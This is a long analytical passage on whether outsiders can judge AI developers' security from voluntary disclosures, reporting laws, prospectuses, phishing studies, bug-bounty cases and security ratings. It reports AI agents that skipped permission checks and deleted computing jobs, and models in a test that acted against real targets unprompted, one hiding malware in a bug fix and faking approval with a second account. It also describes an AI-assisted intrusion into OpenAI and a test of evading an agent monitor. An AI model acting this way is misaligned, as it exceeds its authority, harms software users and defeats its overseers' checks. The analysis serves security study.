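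Eight cases are too few to support a firm rule. Six of them involve OpenAI or Anthropic, and seven date from 2026. The collection also leaves out any successful intrusion that a company noticed and kept secret, which is the kind that matters most here. OpenAI kept one breach secret until it leaked. If journalists find out about one hidden breach in five, that leak suggests there were about five, but if they find out about nearly all of them, that breach may have been the only one. Ilia Kolochenko, a cybersecurity lawyer whom Jackson interviewed, thought the forum breach was likely to be one of many, but he based that on how attractive AI companies are to attackers, not on a count.

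Blocked attacks become public in fewer ways than successful ones. Angry employees, boastful intruders, prosecutors and customers who need a warning can all cause a successful attack to be disclosed sooner than the company would choose. OpenAI disclosed the SweetSpecter attack, Google the attempt to extract Gemini's reasoning and Anthropic the search for an unreleased Claude in general threat reports, at times the companies chose. An outsider had already described the SweetSpecter emails, but not the other two attempts.

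These outside pressures make the public record more informative than a list of blocked attacks alone, but the record still makes weak defenses look stronger than they are. Suppose a developer faces 20 attacks and stops half of them. It publishes all ten blocks, and on average one in four of its ten failures becomes public because customers are affected or someone talks. Outsiders would then see ten blocks and two or three intrusions, and conclude that the developer had stopped about 80% of attacks. Outsiders could correct this estimate if they knew what share of failures stays hidden, but only developers could tell them, and even developers can't count the intrusions they didn't detect.

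## What companies choose to disclose and what the law requires

Outsiders can't count the successful attacks that AI developers keep secret, but economists have worked out when a company benefits more from publishing bad news than from hiding it. Cyberattacks are easy to hide, and a study of listed American companies suggests that some hid the worst ones. Lawmakers have since introduced reporting requirements, but these exclude blocked attacks and mostly keep the reports from the public.

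### When silence gives a company away

In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom separately published an argument now known as unraveling. Suppose investors know that five companies have each had a breach, with losses of $0, $10 million, $20 million, $30 million and $40 million, but don't know which company had which loss. Any company can prove its own figure at no cost.

If all five companies stay silent, investors assume each lost the average, $20 million. The companies that lost nothing or $10 million would rather publish. Once they do, the average among the silent companies rises to $30 million, so the one that lost $20 million publishes too. That raises the average to $35 million, so the company that lost $30 million publishes. Investors can then work out that the last silent company lost $40 million, so it gains nothing by staying silent.

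If this argument applied to AI developers, nobody would need to worry about selective disclosure, because readers would assume the worst whenever a developer stayed silent. But the argument assumes that investors know every company has a loss to report and that publishing has no downside, and neither is true of a secret intrusion.

### How a breached company can hide

Ronald Dye showed in 1985 that unraveling stops when outsiders are unsure whether a company has any news. Woon-Oh Jung and Young Kwon extended the idea in 1988.

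In a hypothetical group of 1,000 companies, 200 have discovered a breach that outsiders don't know about, with losses spread evenly between $0 and $100 million. The other 800 have had no breach but can't prove it. Investors therefore deduct the same amount from the value of every silent company, so a breached company discloses the breach only if its loss is smaller than that deduction.

The break-even loss is about $10 million. The 20 companies that lost less than this publish, while the 180 that lost more, $55 million on average, stay silent, as do the 800 that have nothing to report. Investors who understand this deduct about $10 million (180 × $55 million ÷ 980) from the value of each silent company. A company that lost $60 million is therefore valued about $50 million higher than if it had published. This gain comes at the expense of the unbreached companies, each of which investors undervalue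 by about $10 million.

| Companies with a breach to report, out of 1,000 | Largest loss a company publishes | Share of breached companies that publish |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | $10 million | 10% |
| 600 | $33 million | 33% |
| 800 | $50 million | 50% |
| 1,000 | $100 million | 100% |

In the last row, investors know that every company has had a breach, so every company publishes, as Grossman and Milgrom predicted. Jung and Kwon showed that companies publish worse news as suspicion grows. A leak or an outside researcher's report can therefore push a developer to disclose even if it doesn't name the developer, because readers start to wonder who the victim was.

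Robert Verrecchia had shown in 1983 that a cost of publishing also stops the unraveling. Suppose publishing would cost each of the original five companies $12 million, perhaps through lawsuits or by helping its competitors. The company that lost nothing still publishes, because $12 million is less than the $20 million loss investors would otherwise assume. The average loss among the other four is $25 million, so the company that lost $10 million publishes too, for a total of $22 million. The company that lost $20 million would be down $32 million if it published, which is more than the $30 million average for the last three. It therefore keeps quiet, as do the two with larger losses. Investors know that all three are hiding something but can't tell how much each one lost.

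An AI developer can have both the opportunity and a reason to keep a theft quiet. Few outsiders could tell whether a spy had copied one of its training methods last year, and publicly describing the stolen method would reveal it to everyone else.

Also, each company in these models has only one piece of news, but a real developer that many groups attack has several, and can publish the harmless ones and withhold the rest.

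### Evidence from cyberattacks that companies hid

Researchers can study concealed attacks only if those attacks later come to light. In *Do firms underreport information on cyber-attacks?*, Amir, Levi and Livne (2018) examined 276 attacks on 156 listed American companies between 2010 and 2015. They used a commercial database of disclosed incidents and a public one that includes cases from Verizon's forensic investigations and from about 70 other organizations.

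In 143 cases, the company disclosed the attack before outsiders discovered it or at the same time. In 47, the company had known about the attack for at least two days but said nothing until an outsider exposed it. The researchers could often establish this because companies eventually gave the date they learned of the attack. In the remaining 86 cases, the company treated the attack as too minor to matter, sometimes by ignoring reports about it.

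They then used share prices to estimate how serious the attacks were.

| How the attack became public | Average fall in value, three days | Average fall in value, one month |
|---|---|---|
| The company disclosed it | 0.33% | 0.72% |
| An outsider exposed it | 1.47% | 3.56% |

When the company had kept quiet for at least 14 days, the fall over a month was 4.83%. These larger falls could partly be punishment for the concealment. But the hidden attacks were also more severe by the companies' own damage estimates and by an index based on what the attackers took and how many records.

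Amir and colleagues estimated how strongly investors must suspect an attack before a company discloses it. In Dye's model, the worst loss a company publishes equals the probability that a silent company is hiding something, multiplied by the average hidden loss. If disclosed losses are spread evenly between zero and that worst loss, the worst is twice the average disclosed loss, or 1.44%. Dividing this by the average hidden loss of 3.56% gives a probability of 40%, which would mean that companies disclose only attacks investors already thought fairly likely. Without the assumption of an even spread, the data support only a minimum of 20%.

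The main weakness is that the 47 hidden attacks are only those that outsiders found. A theft of 40 million card numbers is easier to notice than a theft of 400, so the attacks that remain hidden may be milder than those in the sample. The 47 cases also don't show what share of all attacks companies hide. Listed companies disclosed about 300 attacks in those six years, while Verizon counted more than 20,000 data breaches in the American private sector. However, most American companies are not listed and have no investors to inform.

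The researchers also found that companies that kept quiet about attacks had fewer financial analysts following them and weaker corporate governance. Fear of lawsuits seems to discourage some companies from disclosing and encourage others to do so. The researchers' plain-language summary, *Do Firms Under-Report Information on Cyber-Attacks?* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018), suggests that litigation is probably the real reason for silence, since lawsuits follow almost every disclosure. Yet technology companies, which investors sue relatively often, were more likely to disclose. They may have feared a lawsuit over a cover-up more than one over the breach.

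Some evidence suggests that clear rules change how managers behave. In a follow-up study of share trading by company insiders, Amir, Levi and Livne (2019) found significant trading when companies withheld news of an attack. Managers were less likely to trade on that news when state law clearly required them to report it. The trading also makes it harder to believe that managers kept quiet because they thought the attacks were trivial.

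These findings apply only partly to AI developers. Three quarters of the attacks in the 2018 study exposed confidential information such as card numbers, medical records or passwords, and people outside the company can detect thefts like these. Customers and card companies revealed the breach at the retailer Target, and the hackers who broke into LinkedIn posted its users' encrypted passwords online to get help cracking them. A foreign intelligence service that copied model weights would have no reason to tell anyone, and no customer would notice a strange charge. The study's method would miss most such thefts. It also requires a share price, which a private developer doesn't have.

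The data predate the reporting rule that the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) adopted in 2023, and counting reports under the new rule can't show whether companies now hide less. An increase could reflect more honesty, more successful attacks, or cautious lawyers reporting trivial incidents. In the rule's first months, several companies did report incidents they had not determined to be important to investors. A better test would compare the reports with an independent list of victims, such as the names that extortion gangs post on their websites. Even that comparison would miss spying, because spies don't publicize their victims.

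### Good reasons to keep quiet

Withholding details of an attack sometimes protects a company's defenses rather than its reputation. An intruder who learns that the company has noticed a break-in can delete the traces or switch to a second way in that nobody has found. Investigators therefore often prefer to find all of an intruder's access points before closing any. Companies also have good reason to wait when a flaw is unrepaired, because a public description could help other attackers use it. Sony gave this explanation for a short delay in 2011 after a breach of 77 million PlayStation Network accounts.

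A developer may also have to protect whoever warned it. OpenAI never named the source that told it about the SweetSpecter emails. A security company or intelligence service that can watch a group's mailboxes would lose that access if the group found out and switched to other mailboxes.

Police investigations are the clearest reason to delay disclosure. If OpenAI had immediately announced that it had found the recorder in its conference room, investigators would probably not have footage of the suspect returning to check on it.

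All of these reasons justify a delay, but they weaken with time. Amir and colleagues accept that a company may need a few days to assess and repair the damage, but find this less plausible as the weeks pass. Law enforcement can also require a company to stay silent, but Amir and colleagues found no such request in any of the 47 withheld cases. The need for secrecy only partly explains why a company would publish just the attacks it blocked. A successful attack reveals a working route that others might copy, but announcing a blocked attack also alerts the attacker.

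A developer could avoid most of these problems by publishing only a yearly total of intrusions, without dates or methods. But even a total could help a very skilled attacker. If a spy service broke in four times and the company reports finding three intrusions, the service learns that at least one of its own has gone unnoticed. A confidential report to a government agency avoids this but leaves the public no better informed.

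### What developers must report

Five sets of rules are the most relevant to an AI developer. A 2023 SEC rule added a section on cybersecurity, Item 1.05, to Form 8-K, which listed companies use to report important events. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act are state laws about the most advanced AI models. The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a way to meet their obligations under the AI Act. The US Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act of 2022 (CIRCIA) covers companies in sectors such as energy, finance and information technology.

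| Rule | Who receives the report | Deadline | Blocked attempts | Theft of model weights | Does the public see the report? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SEC Form 8-K, Item 1.05 | SEC and investors | Four business days after the company decides the incident is material | In practice, no | If material to investors | Yes |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency services office | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | No | Only if it results in death or injury | No, only anonymized yearly summaries |
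| New York's RAISE Act, from 2027 | State financial regulator's new AI office | 72 hours | No | Wording closely follows California's | No |
| EU code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cybersecurity breach | No | Yes | No |
| CIRCIA, as proposed in 2024 | CISA | 72 hours; 24 hours for a ransom payment | No | Probably, if the developer is covered | No, only anonymized summaries |

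Item 1.05 is the only one of the five that produces a public report about a named company. A listed company must describe the nature, scope and timing of a material incident and its likely effect on the business. An incident is material, roughly, if a reasonable investor would consider it important. The company decides whether an incident is material and must do so without unreasonable delay. It may leave out technical details that would hinder its response, and the US Attorney General can postpone a report that would endanger national security or public safety.

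The SEC defines an incident as an unauthorized occurrence that "jeopardizes" a company's systems or information. An intrusion that staff stop before anything is stolen could meet that definition, but an email deleted by a filter almost certainly doesn't. Almost no blocked attacks would be material. Theft of model weights would probably be material for a company whose business rests on a few models, but a conglomerate with large profits from advertising or cloud computing could more easily argue that such a theft wasn't.

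Five banking and securities associations asked the SEC on 10 April 2026 to rescind or considerably narrow Item 1.05, according to Gharia (2026). They also asked it to abolish or narrow Item 106, which requires companies to describe in their annual reports how they manage cyber risks. The associations had already petitioned the SEC about its disclosure rule in May 2025. In SIFMA's *Joint Trades Letter on Reforming Regulation S-K* (2026), they asked for matching changes to the forms that foreign companies file. The four-day deadline can fall while an intruder is still in the network, and criminals can exploit the duty to disclose. In November 2023, the extortion gang ALPHV complained to the SEC that the software company MeridianLink had failed to report the gang's attack on it.

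Both state laws mention model weights explicitly, but California's treats unauthorized access to weights, or their theft, as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. If a foreign state copied a model and quietly used it for research, the law would not require the developer to report it. New York's legislature originally passed a broader definition, under which theft of weights could be reportable if it demonstrated an increased risk of serious harm. The governor then negotiated amendments that brought the law close to California's. Neither law treats the theft of a training method as an incident.

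California requires large developers to publish a description of how they protect unreleased model weights, and it prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk. Outsiders can therefore read about a developer's intended defenses, but not about how often those defenses fail.

The EU's code goes furthest on reporting theft. Developers that sign it agree to report a serious cybersecurity breach involving their model, including the theft of its weights, within five days. They then update the AI Office at least every four weeks and send a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident. The AI Act still requires a developer that doesn't sign to report serious incidents without undue delay if its model is among the most capable.

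CIRCIA would cover the widest range of thefts, because a substantial loss of any confidential information counts. But companies won't have to report thefts under it until CISA's final rule takes effect, and CISA postponed that rule from its original target of October 2025. The 2024 draft covers most companies above a certain size in the critical sectors, which probably includes the largest AI developers. Under the draft, companies need not report a phishing email that steals one employee's password if another control stops the thief from using it, though they may report such events voluntarily.

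None of the five rules would have required OpenAI to report the SweetSpecter emails. Even today, OpenAI could probably avoid publicly disclosing a theft like the one from its discussion forum. That theft involved no weights and hurt nobody, so the state laws wouldn't apply. OpenAI would have to report it to the SEC only if the company were listed and considered the loss material, and a report under the European code or CIRCIA would be confidential. The laws that most reliably force companies to disclose incidents publicly are older state laws on stolen personal data, which may help explain why developers have been quicker to announce incidents that affected customers.

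In June, Anthropic (2026) published a policy framework that would require the largest developers to tell a federal agency within 15 days about any theft of a covered model's weights, even if no one was hurt. It would also create channels for reporting distillation to the agency and to other developers. Companies would have to run regular penetration tests, in which hired experts try to break in, and tell the agency what categories of problems the testers found and whether they had been fixed.

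This would give the government much more information than it has now. The public would gain little, because Anthropic wants the incident reports exempt from public-records laws. The proposal would also let developers redact public documents to protect trade secrets, model security or national security, though they would have to note the nature of each redaction. Neither the proposal's list of reportable incidents nor California's includes blocked intrusions or stolen training methods.

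### Anthropic's share-offering filing

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must file a prospectus that describes the risks to its business. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, is therefore a rare document in which an AI developer had to describe its weaknesses or risk being sued by investors. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that about 94 of its roughly 300 pages are risk warnings. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) includes a comparison of technology companies' filings, in which Anthropic's risk section is 69,800 words long and Meta's is 15,600.

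One of the warnings concerns people who seek jobs under false identities, a kind of attack that developers rarely discuss. Constantin quotes Anthropic as writing that it has been targeted this way and expects to "continue to be targeted." An applicant who was hired would be an insider with a company laptop, a password and colleagues who answer questions. Anthropic also warns that foreign states and competitors could pressure employees after they join.

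The sentence about applicants establishes little more than that the attempts happened. Anthropic gives no number, so it could have seen five false applicants or five thousand. It doesn't identify who sent them. They could be spies, or people who only want a salary, as many of the North Koreans who take remote jobs under borrowed names apparently do. The word "targeted" would also be accurate whether Anthropic rejected every applicant at the first check, discovered some at an interview, or hired one and found out later.

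The security training company KnowBe4 disclosed much more in July 2024, when it announced that it had hired a North Korean who used a stolen identity and an altered photograph. Its staff noticed after the new employee's laptop began loading malware. The announcement showed that KnowBe4's hiring checks had failed and its monitoring had worked, while Anthropic's sentence provides no evidence about Anthropic's own hiring checks or monitoring.

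Lawyers write this way because a company that leaves out a risk may be sued if the risk materializes, so it is safer to mention everything, and because a precise figure could turn out to be wrong. Describing a real event as only a possibility also creates legal risk. In October 2024 the SEC fined the technology company Unisys $4 million, partly because Unisys had described cyber risks as hypothetical when it knew of two intrusions. The wording "have been and will continue to be" avoids that mistake while revealing no more than necessary.

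Other passages do admit failures. Anthropic wrote that its safeguards against misuse "have been and may in the future again be circumvented", according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Since Anthropic admitted this, the lack of a similar admission about job applicants is a slight reason to think it knew of no serious case. But the company could have judged a brief hire immaterial, and it could not have disclosed a false employee it had not discovered.

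Investors also can't rely on the SEC to have checked the prospectus, which carries the standard notice that no regulator has passed judgment on its accuracy or adequacy. Constantin reports that Anthropic has recruited from the American intelligence community for "internal risk" roles monitoring its own staff, and that the company told the Financial Times it vets employees strictly. Neither detail shows how many impostors the checks catch or miss.

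Anthropic does not give fuller totals when it reports voluntarily. Its September threat report contains detailed case studies and technical traces that other companies can use, but Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that it lacks broader figures on the scale of the misuse. An investor who read both documents would learn that some people try to get hired under false names and that others get around the safeguards, but could not calculate a success rate for either.

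Anthropic's shares began trading in mid-November 2026, so Item 1.05 now applies to it. If Anthropic discovered that a false employee had stolen something and concluded that the theft mattered to investors, it would have four business days from that conclusion to tell the public. It would still have no duty to report the applicants it turned away.

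## Tests and reviews in which the developer does not pick the result

Anthropic's prospectus doesn't give the number of people who tried to get hired under false names, so investors can't calculate how often such attempts fail. Testers can calculate how often theirs fail because they know how many attacks they launched. They also choose how skilled the attacks are and record every failure of the defense. Apparently nobody has published a test of this kind on an AI developer's own network. The best measurements come from other organizations and from simulations, and the evidence about the developers themselves is less complete.

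### What happens when a phishing email arrives

*Phishing in Organizations* (Lain, Kostiainen and Čapkun, 2022) describes one of the largest phishing experiments. Over 15 months, the ETH Zurich researchers sent simulated phishing emails to more than 14,000 employees of a partner company. About a third of the employees clicked on at least one, and about a quarter did something dangerous, such as entering a password. Some employees saw a training page right after falling for an email. The training did not make them more resistant and may have made them more likely to fall for later emails, possibly by giving them a false sense of security.

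Ho, Mirian and colleagues report a similar result from UC San Diego's hospital system in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice* (2025). They sent ten campaigns to more than 19,500 employees over eight months and assigned the training at random. Trained employees fell for the emails only 1.7 percentage points less often than untrained ones. Most people who reached a training page spent a minute or less on it, and employees who had recently completed the annual security course did no better than the rest. By the end, more than half the staff had clicked at least one link.

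Rozema and Davis (2025) repeated the exercise with 12,511 employees of an American financial technology company, in *Anti-Phishing Training (Still) Does Not Work*. They found that training did not significantly affect how many people clicked on the emails or reported them. Click rates rose from 7% for messages that were easy to recognize to 15% for difficult ones. The range was wider in San Diego, where a request to update an Outlook password drew the fewest clicks and a supposed change in the vacation policy drew the most.

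An attacker needs only one victim, so a low click rate can still mean a high chance of success. The last column of the table is for an email sent to ten people, assuming each decides independently whether to click.

| Email | Share who clicked | Chance that at least one of ten clicks |
|---|---|---|
| San Diego: Outlook password | 1.8% | 17% |
| Financial company: easy to recognize | 7% | 52% |
| Financial company: difficult | 15% | 80% |
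| San Diego: vacation policy | 30.8% | 97% |

If training lowered the 15% click rate by 1.7 points, the average reduction in San Diego, the chance that at least one of ten people clicks would fall from 80% to 76%.

Organizations normally exempt test emails from their mail filters, so these figures show how people respond to emails that get past a filter. They make OpenAI's block of the SweetSpecter emails look more valuable, because the company could not have counted on every recipient to recognize the trick. The comparison is rough. AI engineers may be more careful than hospital staff, and SweetSpecter's targets would have had to open a file inside a zip archive, which takes more than a click. But the attackers tailored their message to its recipients, while the experiments used emails that could go to thousands of people.

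The same figures show the risk of relying on the filter. Suppose a filter stops 99% of campaigns, and each campaign that gets through has an 80% chance of fooling somebody. An attacker who tries 50 different campaigns then has a 33% chance of getting at least one click. A developer that expects persistent attackers has to assume that someone will eventually open the attachment, and needs laptop and network controls that work when that happens.

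Employees are more useful as a warning system. The Zurich researchers added a button for reporting suspicious messages, and enough people used it quickly for the company to detect new campaigns early. At the financial company, somebody reported the email before anybody clicked in 36% to 55% of campaigns. But SweetSpecter's campaign reached fewer than ten people, so very few could have reported it. Narrow targeting therefore removes much of the protection that a large and alert workforce provides.

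### Three researchers reach OpenAI's code

In July 2026, three outside researchers broke into OpenAI with the company's permission. They worked in India for a small security firm called Hacktron, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026), and were taking part in an OpenAI program that rewards people who find flaws in the company's security. Under the program's "safe harbor", OpenAI promises not to pursue researchers for breaking in. The Wall Street Journal revealed the case on 17 September, and a Chinese summary of its story, 凤凰网's *外媒曝：黑客用Anthropic的Claude入侵了OpenAI* (2026), gives the sequence of events.

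On 23 July, the researchers found a flaw in Discourse, the software that runs OpenAI's public discussion forum. They asked Claude Opus 4.8 to write code that would exploit the flaw, using a version that Anthropic offers only to vetted security professionals. The code didn't work. That evening Anthropic released Claude Opus 5, and the next day Claude found a way to exploit the flaw.

The researchers got into the forum's server and obtained login tokens, which keep users signed in. To their surprise, the tokens also worked on ChatGPT, and some belonged to OpenAI employees. They could reach a private code repository called Monorepo through an employee's ChatGPT account. People familiar with OpenAI's systems told the Journal that the repository holds the company's secret techniques for making its models faster and more efficient, but probably no model weights.

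The researchers say they stopped when they realized they could read sensitive material. They had looked at so little of it that they could not say what the repository was for. Before stopping, they had used ChatGPT to propose a change to a documentation file, but OpenAI did not accept the change. OpenAI paid them $6,500. It said its review of the repository's records found a "limited read" of metadata and code changes. Discourse fixed the flaw on 25 July, the day it learned of it.

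The researchers' account of what they could have read is compatible with OpenAI's statement of what they did read, but it is a better measure of the defense. According to the published account, the researchers ended the intrusion voluntarily, so they read little by choice, and a spy with the same tokens would have kept reading.

The only later control that visibly held was the one on code changes. A reviewer may have rejected the proposed change, or nobody may have looked at it. Either way, an outsider with an employee's access could propose a change but didn't get it into OpenAI's software. This was a weak test of that control, though, because the researchers made only one harmless proposal and didn't try to disguise anything.

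The route is also an example of layers of defense failing together, since one stolen token led through three seemingly separate systems, from the forum to the chatbot to the code repository. A mail filter would not have helped, because the route did not require an email. Earlier that year, OpenAI's notices about the software packages had described malware on employees' computers reaching internal repositories. Hacktron reached the same kind of target by another route two months later, which suggests that access to code was a recurring weakness and that the package incidents were not just bad luck.

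The attack took three people about two days, less effort than RAND assumes even for OC2, its second-lowest attacker tier, though the researchers had an AI model that ordinary criminals could not simply sign up for. The result shows that a small, skilled team could reach information about how OpenAI trains and runs its models, which thieves want in addition to the model weights. It is compatible with a higher rating for the security of the weights themselves, because RAND's levels concern weights and the repository probably contained none.

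### What a reward program can measure

OpenAI didn't choose Hacktron's target or method, and careful wording couldn't make the result look like a success. But reward programs have the opposite selection problem from developers' reports. Researchers aren't paid for failed attempts, so those attempts leave little public trace.

Suppose 200 people look for a serious flaw, each with a 2% chance of finding one if the defense is strong and a 10% chance if it is weak. At least one of them succeeds 98% of the time against the strong defense and practically always against the weak one. Knowing that somebody broke in is therefore almost as uninformative as knowing that a developer blocked something. It is more useful to know how little work the attack took, how far it went and whether the developer noticed. In the published accounts, OpenAI learned of the intrusion from the researchers.

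The size of the reward also limits what such a program can find. The criminals who claimed to have stolen Mistral's code wanted about $25,000 for it, nearly four times what Hacktron received. Researchers who want to work openly may accept the lower sum, and many care more about their reputation than the money. But the program attracts people who would report a flaw anyway, and OpenAI can't assume that these people find the same routes as thieves who plan to sell what they steal.

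Press coverage distorted the case, and someone who skimmed the news in September 2026 might have thought that criminals had OpenAI's code. *Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude to Break Into OpenAI* (International Business Times, 2026) could easily describe a crime, although the article explains that the researchers were doing security testing. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) likewise mentions the bug-hunting program only below the headline. The phishing reports of October 2024 had the opposite effect, since anyone who skimmed them would have overestimated OpenAI's security.

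OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said in September that after this intrusion and the one at Hugging Face, the company had carried out a serious security audit, found some serious problems and fixed them. This admission is more useful than a claim to have blocked an attack, because it concerns weaknesses that OpenAI went looking for. Without a description of the problems, outsiders can't tell whether any would have let an intruder reach the weights.

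### Ratings on RAND's scale

On 4 December 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3, the level meant to stop criminal syndicates and insiders. The newspaper cited two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). If the ratings are right, neither company meets SL4 or SL5, the levels meant to defend against attacks by leading state services.

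Brianna Rosen, a former official at the US National Security Council who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3". Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, said AI companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She saw a mismatch between what the companies say about their technology's dangers and what they spend on protecting it.

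Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, reports that Rosen wants the companies to isolate systems from outside networks, control their suppliers more tightly and let fewer employees see sensitive information. Rosen also explained that they might hesitate because each of these measures would slow research. If only one developer adopts them, it falls behind its competitors, which supports Neuberger's preference for a requirement that applies to everyone. Rosen thinks the government should also help by sharing classified assessments of the threat and lending its specialists.

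Anthropic disputed the newspaper's characterization of the assessments and said that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a serious objection to a precise rating. An outside assessor can read published policies and talk to people who know the company, but can't see whether an employee has quietly exempted a server from a control, or whether an unpublished control makes up for a weak one. The rating could be too low if the assessor doesn't know about secret protections, or too high if the assessor takes published policies at face value.

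Reuters could not verify the newspaper's report, and neither company immediately answered its questions. Georgakopoulos (2026), in *Σοβαρά κενά κυβερνοασφάλειας στα μοντέλα AI των OpenAI και Anthropic*, and ynet's *חשש בארה"ב* (2026) give the same rating, but they add little confirmation because they took it from the same Financial Times story. The summary above Mehta's article retells the rating less accurately. It puts the companies "below the required" Level 3, which leaves out the possibility that they meet that level and presents a step on a scale as a requirement.

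A separate essay, *Closing the AI Security Gap*, describes the security of leading AI companies as "broadly equivalent" to SL3 and insufficient against states. This somewhat supports the reported rating, but people who follow the subject read many of the same public documents and may make the same mistakes.

The two named experts are more useful than the two anonymous sources because readers can assess their knowledge and motives. Both argue for a larger government role, which gives them a reason to stress weaknesses. But that hardly justifies dismissing their view of state attackers, because Anthropic had already published much the same view.

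### What Anthropic concedes about states and insiders

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report has an appendix on the security of model weights. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blog post by the security commentator Faisal, summarizes the report. Anthropic's protections are meant to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but sophisticated insiders and states with new chains of zero-day flaws are "out of scope". Anthropic adds that no leading AI developer, itself included, is currently secure against such attackers. According to Faisal, the company also said its security for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4 was not good enough and that it was investing heavily to improve it.

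RAND's outside assessors and Anthropic's staff agree that the company isn't ready for a serious attempt by a leading intelligence service, which largely settles the part of the dispute that matters most for judging resistance to states. They may disagree about whether it meets SL3, but Anthropic's statement is consistent with a rating slightly below that level, because RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders and Anthropic excludes sophisticated ones.

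The size of that exclusion depends on who counts as a sophisticated insider. The term might cover only the few engineers who administer the servers holding the weights, whom Anthropic can watch closely. If it also covers staff at the cloud companies that host those servers, the protections could exclude hundreds of people Anthropic doesn't employ. The engineer accused of bugging OpenAI's conference room would be a borderline case, because he was an employee with ordinary technical skills who may have been backed by a foreign government.

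Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder, for three reasons. It keeps adding computing power from providers whose own security varies. AI models improve faster than defenses, so adversaries gain new skills before Anthropic can respond. And as Anthropic gets better at stopping distillation and verifying customers' identities, copying Claude through ordinary customer access becomes harder, which makes stealing the weights more attractive. A report that a developer has blocked a distillation campaign could therefore be a sign that a break-in is more likely.

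The appendix lists ten security controls. Anthropic redacted caveats about six of them and didn't identify which six. It has a good security reason, since an attacker would like to know which controls are weakest. But a reader who gives Anthropic credit for every listed control will be too generous about six of them.

None of this shows how the controls perform in a test. In the summary of its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic wrote that its filters against dangerous requests had gone through reward programs and other attempts to defeat them. It also listed "controls to prevent theft of model weights" there, but did not mention a comparable test. Anthropic may well run such tests privately, as most large companies do.

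It did publish one result from a related test. For three weeks in February and March 2026, a staff member of the evaluator METR tried to defeat the system with which Anthropic monitors AI agents working inside the company. The tester found several weaknesses that Anthropic's own experts had missed when they designed and checked the system, and Anthropic has since fixed some of them. The system watches for misbehaving AI, so the result doesn't apply directly to human intruders.

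An accident revealed another gap in the same kind of monitoring. An Anthropic employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a group of computers with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents that skipped the usual permission checks, and one of them deleted a large number of computing jobs. No monitoring covered any of these agents. Anthropic found out because the jobs were gone. It believed the deletion was a mistake but couldn't confirm this without a record of what the agent had done. An intruder who only copied data from those computers would not have left missing jobs as a sign, though a human intruder might have triggered other alarms. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have stopped the agents from skipping the checks.

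Anthropic deserves some credit for publishing this material, most of which it didn't have to disclose. thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, calls the company's report a moderately positive surprise, assuming Anthropic isn't "silently omitting the worst of it". The blogger had expected mistakes at least as bad and hadn't expected the company to disclose all of them. This reading is sensible because disclosing bad news that a developer could have hidden is good evidence of its honesty, but readers can't tell from the report alone whether Anthropic left out anything worse.

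### How fast attacks are getting cheaper

Hacktron's first attempt failed, and if the researchers had given up on the evening of 23 July, OpenAI or Discourse could truthfully have counted it as a failed attack. Then a new model came out, and within a day the same researchers got in through the same flaw. The new model may not be the only reason they succeeded, since a second day of work might have been enough with the old one. But the case shows how quickly a failed attack can stop being evidence that the next one will fail.

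The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published a more systematic measurement on 1 December 2026 in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is the hardest of the institute's "cyber ranges", which are simulated company networks. The institute had hardened this network and had not planted a way in. The two OpenAI models took it over without human help in every run they completed, finding security flaws through original research. The median run with GPT-6.2 Astra cost $168.

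An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never managed it. As recently as April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview made news by beating a much smaller, weakly defended network at the institute.

Several conditions made the test easier than a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, so a criminal would first have to get around those or find an equally capable model without them. Nobody was defending the network, so conspicuous activity had no consequences for the intruder. A setup mistake also gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The count of completed runs also excludes those that broke off, some of which might have failed. A developer with alert security staff would be a harder target than this simulation, although there is little public evidence that developers catch intruders quickly.

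Even with those reservations, the low price means an attacker can afford many more attempts. RAND's 2024 definition of OC2 describes one capable person with a budget of up to $10,000, enough for 59 attempts at $168 each. If a defense stops 95% of attempts and each attempt is independent, going from one attempt to 59 raises the attacker's chance of getting in at least once from 5% to 95%. The true increase would be smaller, because real attempts on the same network aren't independent and an attempt against a large company would cost more.

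In late July the institute also ran one challenge 122 times with several models, giving them access to the real internet. In ten runs, a model acted against real targets without being asked to. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* counts 19 such actions, 17 by Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious, a model tried to add malware to an open-source project. It hid the code in a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake another person's approval. The poisoned packages that reached OpenAI's computers in spring 2026 exploited the same trust in shared software.

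The SweetSpecter emails now look dated because their malware was already documented. A model that can do original security research can also write a different message for each recipient and new malware that has no published signature. If OpenAI's filter relied on signatures in 2024, its success then is weak evidence of how it would handle such malware. Defenders have the same models, and OpenAI has probably changed its filter since then, which makes the old result even less relevant.

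### Limits that the testers accept

Independent tests have gaps of their own, because somebody has to agree on what the testers may do and somebody decides what to publish.

| Test or review | Who limited it | Attempts on record | How the result became public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing experiments | Researchers and host organizations | All | The researchers published it |
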